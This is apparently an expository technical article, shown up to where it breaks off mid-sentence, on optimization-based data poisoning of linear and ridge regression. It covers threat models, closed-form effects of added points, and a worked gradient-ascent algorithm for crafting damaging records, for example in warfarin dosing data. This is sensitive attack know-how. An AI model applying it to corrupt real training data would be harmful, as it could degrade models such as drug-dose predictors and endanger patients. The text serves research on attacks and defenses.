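# Optimization-based poisoning attacks on linear regression and trimmed-loss defenses

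## Regression, poisoned data and what the attacker is assumed to know

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training records before a machine-learning model is trained. The learning algorithm itself is unmodified, but it produces a model that predicts badly or in a way that suits the attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes poisoning from evasion, in which the attacker manipulates the inputs to a model that has already been trained.

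Linear regression, the standard method for predicting one number from several others, is a convenient target to study because its mathematics is simple enough for an attacker to calculate in advance how an added record will change the fit. This simplicity also helps defenders. The best-known defense, TRIM, fits the model only to the records with the smallest errors. Much of the research since 2018 examines how well this approach works against an attacker who chooses the false records carefully.

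### Linear regression and its loss functions

A training set holds $n$ records. Record $i$ consists of a vector $x_i$ of features (a patient's age, weight and genetic markers, say) and a response $y_i$ (the dose of a drug that the patient needed). Linear regression predicts the response as $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, where $w$ contains one weight for each feature and $b$ is a constant. Training means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimize a loss function. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, the paper that introduced TRIM, write the loss as

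$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(w).$$

The first term is the average squared error on the training data. The second is a penalty on large weights, with $\lambda$ setting its strength. Four common methods differ only in the penalty:

- Ordinary least squares (OLS) has none, so $\Omega(w)=0$.
- Ridge regression uses half the sum of the squared weights, $\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert_2^2$, which shrinks all weights toward zero.
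- LASSO uses the sum of their absolute values, $\lVert w\rVert_1$, which can set some weights to exactly zero and so drop those features.
- The elastic net mixes the ridge and LASSO penalties.

For example, three patients might have body weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and doses of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 on a similar scale. OLS gives the line $f(x) = 0.15 + 0.5x$. With $\lambda = 1/3$, ridge regression halves the slope to 0.25. LASSO with the same $\lambda$ reduces the slope to 0 and predicts the average dose, 0.4, for every patient.

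A residual is a point's response minus the model's prediction for it. The OLS line predicts 0.15, 0.40 and 0.65 for the three patients, so the residuals are −0.05, 0.10 and −0.05. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of their squares, here 0.005.

Leverage measures how strongly a point can pull the fit because its features lie far from the others. For OLS with a single feature, the leverage of point $i$ is

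$$h_i = \frac1n + \frac{(x_i-\bar x)^2}{\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^2},$$

where $\bar x$ is the average of the feature. If someone raises $y_i$ by some amount, the prediction at $x_i$ rises by $h_i$ times that amount. The middle patient has leverage 1/3 and the other two have 5/6. Adding 0.3 to the middle patient's dose lifts the whole line by 0.1 and leaves the slope as it was. Adding 0.3 to the heaviest patient's dose, which makes it 0.9, steepens the slope from 0.5 to 0.8.

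After the second change, the three points lie exactly on one line, so all the residuals are zero, including the false record's. But the new line's MSE against the true doses is 0.03, six times the old figure. Because training error can fall while the model gets worse, poisoning studies score an attack by the MSE on clean test data. From here on, MSE means this test error unless stated otherwise.

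### How poison could reach a model

Predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin is a realistic case. Too much warfarin causes bleeding and too little allows clots, and researchers have fitted regression models that predict the right dose for each patient, using data from the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium. The consortium brought together 22 research groups from 11 countries and more than 5,700 patients, according to the review *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, count 59 contributors, who each supplied about 1.7% of the data on average.

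That comes to roughly a hundred patients per contributor. One dishonest participant could therefore submit a hundred records with invented features and doses, without breaking into any computer. Müller and colleagues simulated poisoning on about this scale and found that it made the predicted doses noticeably worse. The possible motives they list include a malicious doctor's personal reasons and a company's financial interest in damaging a competitor's reputation. Where software collects data automatically from the web, an attacker only has to leave false records where the crawler will find them.

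### Where the attacks came from

According to NIST, the first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and misled a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, treated choosing a false record as an optimization problem. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes of data with a boundary. They took an image of a handwritten digit, gave it the wrong label, and adjusted its pixels step by step in whatever direction most increased the classifier's error on a separate set of images. In example runs with 100 training images, a single such point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, a much larger increase than the wrong label alone caused.

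Mei and Zhu (2015) brought regression into the study of poisoning attacks with *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*. Machine teaching is the study of how to design a training set that leads a learner to the model the teacher wants, and Mei and Zhu observed that a poisoner has the same task. They wrote it as a bilevel problem, an optimization problem whose objective depends on the solution of a second one. The attacker chooses the data, the learner fits a model to them, and the attacker's objective depends on the fitted model.

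One of their demonstrations used the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. An OLS line through the 101 points slopes downward by 0.1 days a year, a sign of warming, and the hypothetical attacker wanted to hide this trend by changing the counts as little as possible. If the total change is measured as a sum of squares, the best attack makes modest adjustments across the whole series. If it is measured as a sum of absolute values, the best attack makes one large change to the final year, at the end of the series, where leverage is greatest.

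In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, from the same year, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) attacked LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net. They used these methods to select features for detecting malicious PDF files, so the aim was still classification. By poisoning less than 5% of the training samples, they could make LASSO's selection almost random.

Jagielski and colleagues adapted that attack to regression. A classifier's label can take only a few values, but a regression response can be adjusted continuously, so their attack optimizes the response together with the features. They tested attacks and defenses on health care, loan and housing data. They call the work the first systematic study of poisoning for linear regression, which is a fair description. But Mei and Zhu had poisoned a regression on the lake data three years earlier, so Jagielski and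 colleagues are wrong to say that nobody had considered a poisoning attack in a regression setting.

### The threat model

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Poisoning results are comparable only if their threat models roughly match, and often they do not.

An attacker may aim for an availability attack, which raises the error on inputs in general until the model is useless, or an integrity attack, which changes the predictions for chosen inputs and leaves the others alone. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, call these indiscriminate and targeted attacks. They also distinguish attackers who want any error from those who want a particular one, such as predictions that are always too high. Most work on regression, including theirs and that of Jagielski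 and colleagues, deals with availability attacks. The same method would work for integrity attacks, since the attacker would only have to compute the damage on the chosen inputs instead of on a general sample.

**Knowledge.** In a white-box attack the attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm. In a black-box attack the attacker works from substitute data or from queries to the model. These labels hide a good deal of variation:

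| Attack | Training data | Learning algorithm | Further details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, white-box | Known | Known | Fitted parameters also known |
| Jagielski and colleagues, black-box version of the same attack | Substitute data | Known | Attacker estimates the parameters from the substitute data |
| Jagielski and colleagues, statistical attack | Estimated mean and covariance | Unknown | Attacker can query the model |
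| Müller and colleagues, black-box | Smaller substitute dataset | Unknown | Attacker knows the range of plausible responses |
| Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, "limited knowledge" | Known | Known | Defense unknown |

Jagielski and colleagues call an attack black-box when the attacker knows the features and the algorithm but not the original training data. NIST reserves that term for attackers with minimal or no knowledge, calls intermediate cases gray-box, and classifies these attacks as white-box and gray-box. The white-box assumption is rarely realistic, but it shows how much damage poisoning can do, and a defense that withstands a white-box attack need not rely on keeping the data secret.

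**Capability.** In Jagielski and colleagues' threat model, the attacker adds records to the training set but does not change existing ones. Each added record is a poisoning point, and the attacker sets both its features and its response, as the dishonest warfarin contributor could. Other attackers control less. Someone who uploads malware samples, for example, chooses the file's contents but not the label an antivirus program will give it.

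Poisoning points must also lie in a feasible box, usually 0 to 1 for every feature and for the response, which is the range of the training data after rescaling. The box rules out values that would immediately reveal the attack. Müller and colleagues give the example of a room temperature of −400 degrees Celsius.

Work in theoretical statistics often assumes a stronger adversary. In *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (2018), the adversary can change any records, up to a fixed share of the sample. Peter Huber's older contamination model only lets it add records. Replacing records gives the adversary more power because each false record also removes a true one, and the adversary can choose to remove the most informative ones.

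Researchers disagree about how many points an attacker can plausibly control. Jagielski and colleagues note that earlier papers rarely let the attacker have more than 20% of the training set, on the ground that nobody controls more than a small fraction of the participants in, say, a crowdsourcing project. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think larger shares are realistic when the data come from sensors, because a few suppliers make most of the devices and one vulnerability may expose many of them with little extra effort.

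### Two ways to count the poison

With $n$ clean points and $p$ poisoning points, the poison-to-clean ratio is $\alpha = p/n$. The poisoning rate is the share of the whole training set that is poisoned:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{p}{n+p} = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

If an attacker adds 75 points to 300 clean ones, $\alpha$ is 0.25 and $\varepsilon$ is 20%. If the attacker instead replaces 75 of the 300, only 225 clean points remain, so $\alpha$ is 1/3 and $\varepsilon$ is 25%.

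The literature sometimes confuses the poisoning rate with the ratio $\alpha$. Jagielski and colleagues define both, but their definition of the poisoning rate has a misprint that gives the number of clean points instead of the number of poisoned ones. Müller and colleagues describe their $\varepsilon$ as the fraction of the dataset that is poisoned, but their statement of TRIM keeps the total number of points divided by $1+\varepsilon$, which is correct only if $\varepsilon$ is the ratio $\alpha$. With 375 points of which 20% are poisoned, entering 0.2 keeps 312 points. Only 300 are clean, so at least 12 poisoned points stay in the fit however well the algorithm sorts them.

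Theoretical papers also use $\alpha$ for other quantities. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (2019) uses it for the corrupted fraction of the data, and *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the probability that a response is clean. From here on, $\alpha$ always means $p/n$.

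### Random, oblivious and adaptive corruption

Corruption also differs in what it may depend on. Random corruption is accidental, as when a clerk misplaces the decimal point in one dose out of fifty. Oblivious corruption may be malicious, but the errors in the responses must be statistically independent of the features, as when a saboteur draws lots to choose 40% of the doses and adds 0.5 to each. In adaptive corruption, the attacker sees the data first and may base the errors on the features, the noise and the learning algorithm, as when the saboteur finds the heaviest patient and falsifies that patient's dose.

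Diakonikolas and colleagues state the oblivious case formally. The response is $y = x^\top\beta + z$, where $\beta$ is the true weight vector and the error $z$ is independent of $x$ and equals zero with some positive probability. The independence makes it possible to recover $\beta$ accurately even when most responses are wrong, whereas no useful guarantee is possible against an unrestricted adversary who corrupts more than half of the data. Optimized poisoning violates this independence condition, because even an attacker who has seen only substitute data chooses each false response based on the features of its record.

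"Oblivious" has a second meaning in the literature. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024), an oblivious adversary must commit to the corruptions before the sample is drawn. This adversary could still plan to falsify the dose of every patient above a certain weight, so the errors can depend on weight, unlike independent noise. The paper proves that an algorithm robust to this oblivious adversary can be converted into one robust to the adaptive adversary, though the new algorithm needs a larger sample. The result does not help an algorithm whose guarantee requires the errors to be independent of the features.

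"Adaptive" is also ambiguous. Security researchers usually call an attack adaptive when its designer knows the defense and works around it. The attack of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues is not adaptive in this sense, because their attacker does not know which defense is in use. The corruption is adaptive only in the sense that the attacker computes it from the training data.

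## Why chosen points shift the fit more than random outliers

Ten false records can ruin a regression or barely change it, depending on whether their errors pull the fit in the same direction. For ordinary least squares and ridge regression, a short formula gives the exact effect of any set of added points, and therefore how much an attacker gains by choosing them.

### The exact shift

Let the matrix $X$ hold the clean features, one row per record, and let the vector $y$ hold the clean responses. $X_p$ and $y_p$ hold the same things for the $p$ poisoning points. A column of ones in both matrices takes care of the constant $b$, and $\theta$ stands for all the fitted numbers together. Ridge regression on the clean data picks the $\theta$ that minimizes $\lVert y-X\theta\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. This solution, $\theta_{\text{old}}$, satisfies

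$$(X^\top X+\lambda I)\,\theta_{\text{old}} = X^\top y.$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives OLS. Here $\lambda$ is for a loss that sums the squared errors, so it is $n/2$ times the $\lambda$ in the averaged loss given earlier. Most software doesn't penalize the intercept, which sets the matching diagonal entry of $\lambda I$ to zero.

The poisoning points add a term to each side:

$$(X^\top X+X_p^\top X_p+\lambda I)\,\theta_{\text{new}} = X^\top y+X_p^\top y_p.$$

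Now replace $X^\top y$ with the left side of the first equation, and subtract $(X^\top X+X_p^\top X_p+\lambda I)\,\theta_{\text{old}}$ from both sides. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

$$\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta_{\text{old}} = (X^\top X+X_p^\top X_p+\lambda I)^{-1}\,X_p^\top\,(y_p-X_p\theta_{\text{old}}).$$

This is exact for any number of added points, and it follows from the closed form of the poisoned fit that Jagielski and colleagues use in an appendix. They also prove that replacing every clean response with the clean model's own prediction leaves the poisoned OLS fit unchanged. The clean responses therefore affect the poisoned fit only through $\theta_{\text{old}}$, so the scatter of the clean data around the line gives no protection.

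The last factor, $r=y_p-X_p\theta_{\text{old}}$, contains the poisoning points' residuals from the clean fit. A poisoning point on the clean line has zero residual, so it does not pull the fit away from that line.

Multiplying by $X_p^\top$ adds up the pulls, since $X_p^\top r=\sum_j r_jx_j$. The squared length of this sum is

$$\sum_j r_j^2\lVert x_j\rVert^2+\sum_{j\neq k} r_jr_k\,x_j^\top x_k.$$

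The $p$ terms $r_j^2\lVert x_j\rVert^2$ are never negative. Each of the $p(p-1)$ cross terms measures whether two points pull the fit in the same direction. These cross terms cancel on average if the residuals have random signs, but an attacker can make all of them positive.

The inverse matrix turns the pull into movement. It is large in directions where the features vary little, because the clean data say little about the slope there. The poisoning points' own features also appear in it, so a very distant point stiffens the fit in its own direction. This is easiest to see with a single added point $(x_0,y_0)$, for which Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, derive

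$$\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta_{\text{old}}=\frac{A x_0\,(y_0-x_0^\top\theta_{\text{old}})}{1+h_0},\qquad h_0=x_0^\top A x_0.$$

For OLS, $A=(X^\top X)^{-1}$. Ridge regression changes only $A$, to $(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}$. The number $h_0$ measures how far the new point lies from the clean features, and the leverage defined earlier equals $h_0/(1+h_0)$ once the point is in the data. Refitting shrinks the point's residual by a factor of $1+h_0$, so a defense based on residuals can miss a false record with high leverage.

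### Ten points that pull together

Take a model with one feature, no constant and no penalty. There are 100 clean points, each with $x=1$ or $x=-1$, and an attacker adds 10 more whose responses lie 4 above or below the clean line. Every $x^2$ is 1, so the matrix in the formula is just the number 110, and the slope shifts by

$$\frac{1}{110}\sum_{j=1}^{10}x_jr_j.$$

If coin tosses decide whether each response is too high or too low, each product $x_jr_j$ is equally likely to be 4 or −4. The sum then has mean zero and standard deviation $4\sqrt{10}\approx12.6$, so the slope's shift has a standard deviation of 0.115. An attacker can shift the slope more by placing responses above the line where $x=1$ and below it where $x=-1$. Every product is then 4, so the sum is 40 and the slope shifts by 0.364. Falsifying 10 of 110 existing responses by 4 gives the same figures because the features don't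 change.

The difference is starker in a data set a hundred times larger. Because every $x^2$ is 1, the added MSE on clean data equals the square of the slope's shift.

| | 110 points, 10 false | 11,000 points, 1,000 false |
|---|---|---|
| Slope shift, random signs (one standard deviation) | 0.115 | 0.0115 |
| Slope shift, matched signs | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| Added MSE, random signs (average) | 0.013 | 0.00013 |
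| Added MSE, matched signs | 0.13 | 0.13 |

If the residuals have size $r$, matched signs shift the slope by $pr/(n+p)=\varepsilon r$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate. Random signs shift it by about $\sqrt p\,r/(n+p)=\varepsilon r/\sqrt p$. Matched signs therefore make the slope shift $\sqrt p$ times as large and the added MSE $p$ times as large.

If the poisoning rate stays fixed as the dataset grows, the damage from random outliers shrinks at the same rate as ordinary sampling error, so a larger sample makes up for it. The damage from matched points stays at $\varepsilon r$ however large the sample is. It shrinks only if the poisoning rate falls, for example because the number of false records is fixed while the number of true ones keeps rising.

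The effects of random outliers cancel only if their residuals average zero and do not depend on the features. If someone adds 4 to the responses of randomly chosen records, the errors still cancel in the slope, but the fitted intercept rises by about 0.36. If someone instead invents responses that average zero without looking at $x$, their residuals around a sloping line do depend on $x$, because the line predicts high values at one end and low values at the other. A share $\varepsilon$ of such records flattens the slope by that same share on average, about 9% in the small example, however large the dataset is. Random outliers can therefore do lasting harm, though less than an attacker could do with the same number of records.

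The advantage also shrinks when there are many features, because random errors disturb every weight a little and these disturbances add up. With $d$ independent features, each equal to ±1, and far more data than features, matching the errors' signs to one feature multiplies the added MSE by about $1+(p-1)/d$. With $p = 1{,}000$ poisoning points and $d = 10$ features, the factor is about 100.

The same expression gives a much smaller value, about 1.4, for the housing data that Jagielski and colleagues used, which have 275 features after encoding and roughly 120 poisoning points at a 20% poisoning rate. This is a rough guide, because the housing features are correlated and the training set is small. But it suggests that on such wide data an attacker gains little from choosing only the signs of the errors and needs to choose the features as well.

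### What leverage adds

In the one-feature example, let the attacker move all 10 points out to $x=c$ while their responses stay 4 above the clean line. The slope now shifts by

$$\frac{10\cdot c\cdot 4}{100+10c^2}.$$

The shift is 0.364 at $c=1$, as before, rises to 0.571 at $c=2$, and peaks at 0.632 when $c=\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$. It then falls, returning to 0.364 at $c=10$, where the poisoning points are so far out that a small change in slope brings the line close to them. Their residuals after refitting are only 0.36, compared with 3.6 at $c=1$, so the attacker gets the same shift from points that look far less suspicious in the poisoned fit.

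Random outliers also shift the fit more when they have high leverage. Placing them at $x=\pm3.2$ with random signs raises the standard deviation of the shift from 0.115 to 0.2, but matched signs still produce a shift $\sqrt{10}$ times that size.

If the poisoning points' squared residuals, measured from the clean OLS line, average $r^2$, then no choice of features can raise the error on the clean training data by more than $\alpha r^2/4$, where $\alpha=p/n$. This bound follows from rescaling the features so that $X^\top X$ becomes the identity matrix. In each direction, the formula then multiplies the poison's pull by a factor of the form $s/(1+s^2)$, which never exceeds one half, where $s$ measures how far out the poisoning points lie. In the example, $\alpha=0.1$ and $r=4$ give a bound of 0.4, which is the square of 0.632.

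The attacker can raise this ceiling by making the residuals larger, and distant features also help with that. The feasible box does not limit what the clean model predicts at a corner where no real record lies. If it predicts 3 there, a response of 0 has a residual of −3, even though every number in the record is within range. Jagielski and colleagues found that the most effective poisoning points are near the corners, and that the gradient of the damage moves each response further from the clean line.

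Other work on undefended regressions fits this account. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020) observe in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* that added points distributed like the clean data cause no excess loss, so they design their attack to make the training data more dispersed. When Carnerero-Cano and colleagues (2026) attacked undefended ridge regression, the test error rose as they loosened the constraint keeping the poisoning points close to the clean data.

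### Measured comparisons with random points

Few papers directly measure the gap between chosen and random points. A fair test would use the same number of points and the same range for each, and would fit the regression without any defense. The best-known figures from Jagielski and colleagues come from different comparisons. Their attack produced an MSE up to 6.83 times that of an older gradient-based attack and up to 155.7 times that of the unpoisoned model. They also compared it with a statistical attack that, like theirs, pushes its points to the corners and picks the most damaging response. None of these baselines uses random outliers, so neither figure shows how much more damage optimized points do than random ones.

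Li and colleagues used ordinary least squares to predict returns on the Istanbul Stock Exchange from seven international indexes, with 536 records. The attacker wanted to change a chosen regression coefficient and could add one record, whose length as a vector (features and response together) was limited. Li and colleagues find the best choice of record exactly by computing the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the clean data.

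For comparison, they drew 10,000 random points, scaled each to the same length, and kept the one that worked best. In one experiment, the attacker tried to lower the fourth coefficient with a point of length 0.2. In another, the attacker tried to shrink the fifth coefficient toward zero with a point of length 0.1. The computed point did much better than the best random one both times, though the paper shows the difference only in a plot.

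The best of 10,000 random tries is much stronger than a typical accidental outlier, so the comparison, if anything, understates the gap. But it measures only part of what an attacker can gain, because a single point has no other poisoning points to align with. The factor of $\sqrt p$ therefore plays no role, and the advantage comes entirely from choosing the right features and residual. The length limit was also generous, since daily stock returns rarely exceed a few hundredths. The attack targeted one coefficient, so we can't draw a definite conclusion about MSE from the result.

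Li and colleagues also tried the harder task of changing one coefficient while leaving the other six almost unchanged. In shrinking the sixth coefficient, both an exact method and gradient descent did far better than the best random point. The two optimizers performed alike up to a length limit of about 0.7. Beyond that, gradient descent got worse as the limit was relaxed, because it tended to settle on points at the edge of the allowed region. At a limit of 1, the exact method found a single record that brought the sixth coefficient to zero and left the others unchanged. Random search does poorly at this task because a random point disturbs all the coefficients at once.

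This work has no comparable test that uses many poisoning points and measures MSE, so the factor of $p$ in added MSE is supported only by the algebra. The algebra suggests that an attacker can get much of the benefit with little computation, by picking one direction and making every point pull the fit that way. *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021) supports this for linear classifiers. Its simple heuristic did at least as much damage as full bilevel optimization, with much less computation.

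### What the ridge penalty does

A larger penalty $\lambda$ reduces the shift for given residuals because $\lambda$ is part of the matrix being inverted. In the one-feature example, $\lambda=110$ doubles the denominator and halves the shift for both random and matched signs, so the ratio between the two shifts remains $\sqrt p$.

The penalty can make the poisoned model worse even when it reduces the shift, because it also pulls the clean fit toward zero. If the true slope in the example is 1, the clean points lie exactly on the line, and $\lambda=10$, the penalty moves the poisoned slope closer to 1 when the attack steepens it (1.25 instead of 1.36). When the attack flattens the slope, the penalty moves it further from 1 (0.58 instead of 0.64), so an attacker who can choose the direction would flatten it.

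Ridge regression is more useful against attacks on features that hardly vary in the clean data. Suppose the example has a second feature, unrelated to the first, that is always ±0.1 and has no effect on the response. The attacker adds 10 points where the first feature is 0, the second is 0.3 and the response is 4. OLS then gives the second feature a weight of 6.3, which adds 0.40 to the MSE on clean data. With $\lambda=10$ the weight is 1.0, and the total added error falls to about 0.02, including the error from shrinking the first weight from 1 to 0.91. An attacker who knows about the penalty would go back to flattening the first slope, which adds 0.17, less than half of what the attack on the second feature adds under OLS.

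The best $\lambda$ thus depends on the attack, which the learner does not know. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, studied how to choose $\lambda$ on poisoned data. They tested logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a class, and neural networks with two hidden layers, but not linear regression. These classifiers had to distinguish two kinds of image, such as handwritten zeros and eights. The attacker replaced up to 35% of 5,000 training images with optimized ones.

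With no penalty, the test error of logistic regression rose sharply under attack. The same happened when $\lambda$ was chosen by cross-validation on clean data before the attack. A very large fixed $\lambda$ kept the increase moderate but made the classifier less accurate on clean data. The best compromise was to learn $\lambda$ on a small trusted set of 500 or 1,000 images, even though the attacker knew that set and tried to raise the error on it. This also kept the increase moderate, and it reduced accuracy on clean data only slightly. The learned penalty grew with the amount of poison and then leveled off. Squared and absolute-value penalties worked about equally well. The benefit was larger for neural networks than for logistic regression.

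These results depend on the trusted set. With ordinary cross-validation on poisoned data, the validation folds would also contain false records, so the learner would tune $\lambda$ partly to fit the poison. A larger trusted set did not always help, because the attacker could use it too.

It is unclear how far the findings apply to ridge regression. In logistic regression, the pull of a badly misclassified point on the fit levels off at a limit set by the size of its features, but in least squares it keeps growing in proportion to the residual. A penalty that limits the attack in logistic regression may therefore be too weak in ridge regression.

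## Computing the attack with gradients through the fitted model

An attacker can use the formula for the shift to calculate how a given set of poisoning points will change the fit. To search for the most damaging set, Jagielski and colleagues use gradient ascent. They start with rough poisoning points, calculate how small changes to each point's features and response would alter the poisoned model's error, and move the points in the direction that increases it.

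### The bilevel problem

Let $D$ be the $n$ clean training points and $D_p$ the $p$ poisoning points, which must all lie in the feasible box. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_{D_p}\; W(\theta^\star)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^\star=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathcal L(D\cup D_p,\,\theta).$$

The second part is the learner's ordinary training problem, solved on clean and poisoned points together. The function $W$ measures the fitted model's error on untainted data. The poisoning points affect $W$ only through the fitted parameters $\theta^\star$, so the attacker needs to know how $\theta^\star$ changes when a poisoning point moves.

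The attacker can choose which untainted data to use in the objective. Xiao and colleagues used the learner's own penalized loss on the clean training points, which requires no extra data. Jagielski and colleagues tried both this and the mean squared error on a separate validation set. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* includes the poisoning points in the objective as well. That objective can rise just because the model fits the poisoning points badly, even if its other predictions stay accurate.

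### Differentiating the fit

For ridge regression, the derivative has a closed form. Write $f(x)=w^\top x+b$ for the poisoned model and $N=n+p$ for the size of the poisoned training set, and let $\lambda$ be the penalty in the averaged loss. At the minimum, the gradient of the loss is zero. Dividing it by 2 gives

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)x_i+\frac{\lambda}{2}w=0,\qquad \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)=0.$$

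Now pick one poisoning point $(x_c,y_c)$ and move its features slightly. The learner refits, so both equations must still hold, and $w$ and $b$ must change by exactly the amounts that keep the left sides at zero. Differentiating the equations with respect to $x_c$ therefore gives a linear system for the unknown derivatives:

$$\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix} S+\frac{\lambda}{2}I & \mu\\ \mu^\top & 1\end{bmatrix}}_{H}\begin{bmatrix}\partial w/\partial x_c\\ \partial b/\partial x_c\end{bmatrix}=-\frac1N\begin{bmatrix} M\\ w^\top\end{bmatrix}.$$

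Here $S=\frac1N\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$ and $\mu=\frac1N\sum_i x_i$, with both sums over all $N$ points, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix $M=x_cw^\top+(f(x_c)-y_c)I$ gives the direct effect of moving $x_c$. $H$ is half the Hessian of the loss (its matrix of second derivatives).

To optimize the response together with the features, the attacker adds one column for $y_c$:

$$\begin{bmatrix}\partial w/\partial x_c & \partial w/\partial y_c\\ \partial b/\partial x_c & \partial b/\partial y_c\end{bmatrix}=-\frac1N\,H^{-1}\begin{bmatrix} M & -x_c\\ w^\top & -1\end{bmatrix}.$$

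Jagielski and colleagues print these formulas with $2/n$ in place of $1/N$ and $\lambda$ in place of $\lambda/2$, which does not match their loss. The wrong leading factor changes only the length of a step, but the wrong penalty also changes its direction slightly. Xiao and colleagues put a ½ in front of the squared error, so $\lambda$ is correct in their version.

The chain rule turns the change in the fit into a change in damage. Let $g$ be the gradient of $W$ with respect to $(w,b)$. For the error on $m$ validation points $(x'_j,y'_j)$, this is

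$$g=\frac2m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(f(x'_j)-y'_j\bigr)\begin{bmatrix}x'_j\\1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The attacker can solve $Hv=g$ once and split the solution $v$ into a part $v_w$ for the weights and a part $v_b$ for the constant. With $r_c=y_c-f(x_c)$, the point's residual from the poisoned fit, the gradients become

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial y_c}=\frac1N\bigl(v_w^\top x_c+v_b\bigr),\qquad \frac{\partial W}{\partial x_c}=\frac1N\Bigl[r_c\,v_w-\bigl(v_w^\top x_c+v_b\bigr)w\Bigr].$$

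The same $v$ works for every poisoning point until the next refit.

The system always has a solution when $\lambda>0$. OLS can fail because $H$ has no inverse if some features are redundant. This happens, for example, when a categorical feature gets one column per category, since those columns add up to the constant column.

LASSO and the elastic net need more care because the absolute value in their penalties has no derivative at zero. Xiao and colleagues obtain the penalty's slope from the zero-gradient condition and use the same system, with no penalty term in $H$ for LASSO and a reduced one for the elastic net. This is only approximate for LASSO. A weight that LASSO has set to zero normally stays at zero under a small change, so an exact derivative would include only the features with nonzero weights.

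### The algorithm

The attack repeats this calculation many times:

1. Copy $p$ random clean records and move their responses toward or onto the opposite end of the range. The choice of starting response affects the result.
2. Fit the model to the clean and poisoned points together.
3. Take one poisoning point, compute its gradient, and try a step in that direction. Clip any value that leaves the box back to its edge, then refit. If the damage has not risen, try a shorter step.
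4. Move on to the next point, using the refitted model.
5. After going through all $p$ points, start again. Stop when a full pass changes $W$ by less than a small threshold.

Jagielski and colleagues tested seven initial step sizes from 0.01 to 1 and kept the one that did the most damage. They shortened a failed step by a quarter and stopped when a pass changed $W$ by less than 0.00001. Their code also updates different points in parallel on different processor cores, rather than strictly in sequence.

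Xiao and colleagues point out that revisiting the points is more flexible than adding them one at a time and never changing them. They also propose a variant for features that can take only certain values, such as word counts. The attacker tries changing each of the few features with the largest gradients separately and keeps the most damaging change. Clipping alone can leave such features with invalid values, such as a house that is 40% in one neighborhood and 70% in another, which a simple validity check would catch.

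### One update by hand

The three patients from the first section have body weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 and doses of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. OLS fits the line $0.15+0.5x$, with an error of 0.005 on these points. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the error on the three real patients and adds a copy of the middle patient's record with the dose changed to 0.

The false record lies at the average body weight, so it lowers the line without tilting it. The poisoned fit is $0.05+0.5x$, and the error rises to 0.015. The fit misses the three true doses by −0.05, −0.20 and −0.05, so

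$$g=\frac23\begin{bmatrix}-0.15\\-0.30\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}-0.1\\-0.2\end{bmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{bmatrix}0.375&0.5\\0.5&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad v=H^{-1}g=\begin{bmatrix}0\\-0.2\end{bmatrix}.$$

The false record's residual is $r_c=0-0.3=-0.3$. With $N=4$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial y_c}=\frac{-0.2}{4}=-0.05,\qquad \frac{\partial W}{\partial x_c}=\frac{(-0.3)(0)-(-0.2)(0.5)}{4}=0.025.$$

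The attacker should lower the dose and raise the body weight. The dose is already 0, so clipping keeps it there. Raising the body weight helps because the clean line is higher at larger body weights, so a dose of 0 is further below it. A step of size 10, which is larger than Jagielski and colleagues used but convenient here, moves the record to a body weight of 0.75. After refitting, the gradient there is 0.054. A second step of the same size would take the body weight past its upper limit of 1, so clipping sets it to 1.

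| | False record (weight, dose) | Fitted line | Error on the real patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.5, 0) | $0.05+0.50x$ | 0.015 |
| After one update | (0.75, 0) | $0.12+0.32x$ | 0.025 |
| After two updates | (1, 0) | $0.21+0.15x$ | 0.040 |

At this corner both gradients point out of the box, so the algorithm stops.

### Where the gradient sends a point

Jagielski and colleagues give a geometric explanation for OLS, with $W$ measured on the clean training data. Let $w_0$ be the clean model's weights and let $\Delta_c$ be the poisoned model's prediction at $x_c$ minus the clean model's prediction there. At low poisoning rates, $H$ is close to the same matrix computed from the clean data alone, and the inverse almost cancels out. The gradients are then roughly

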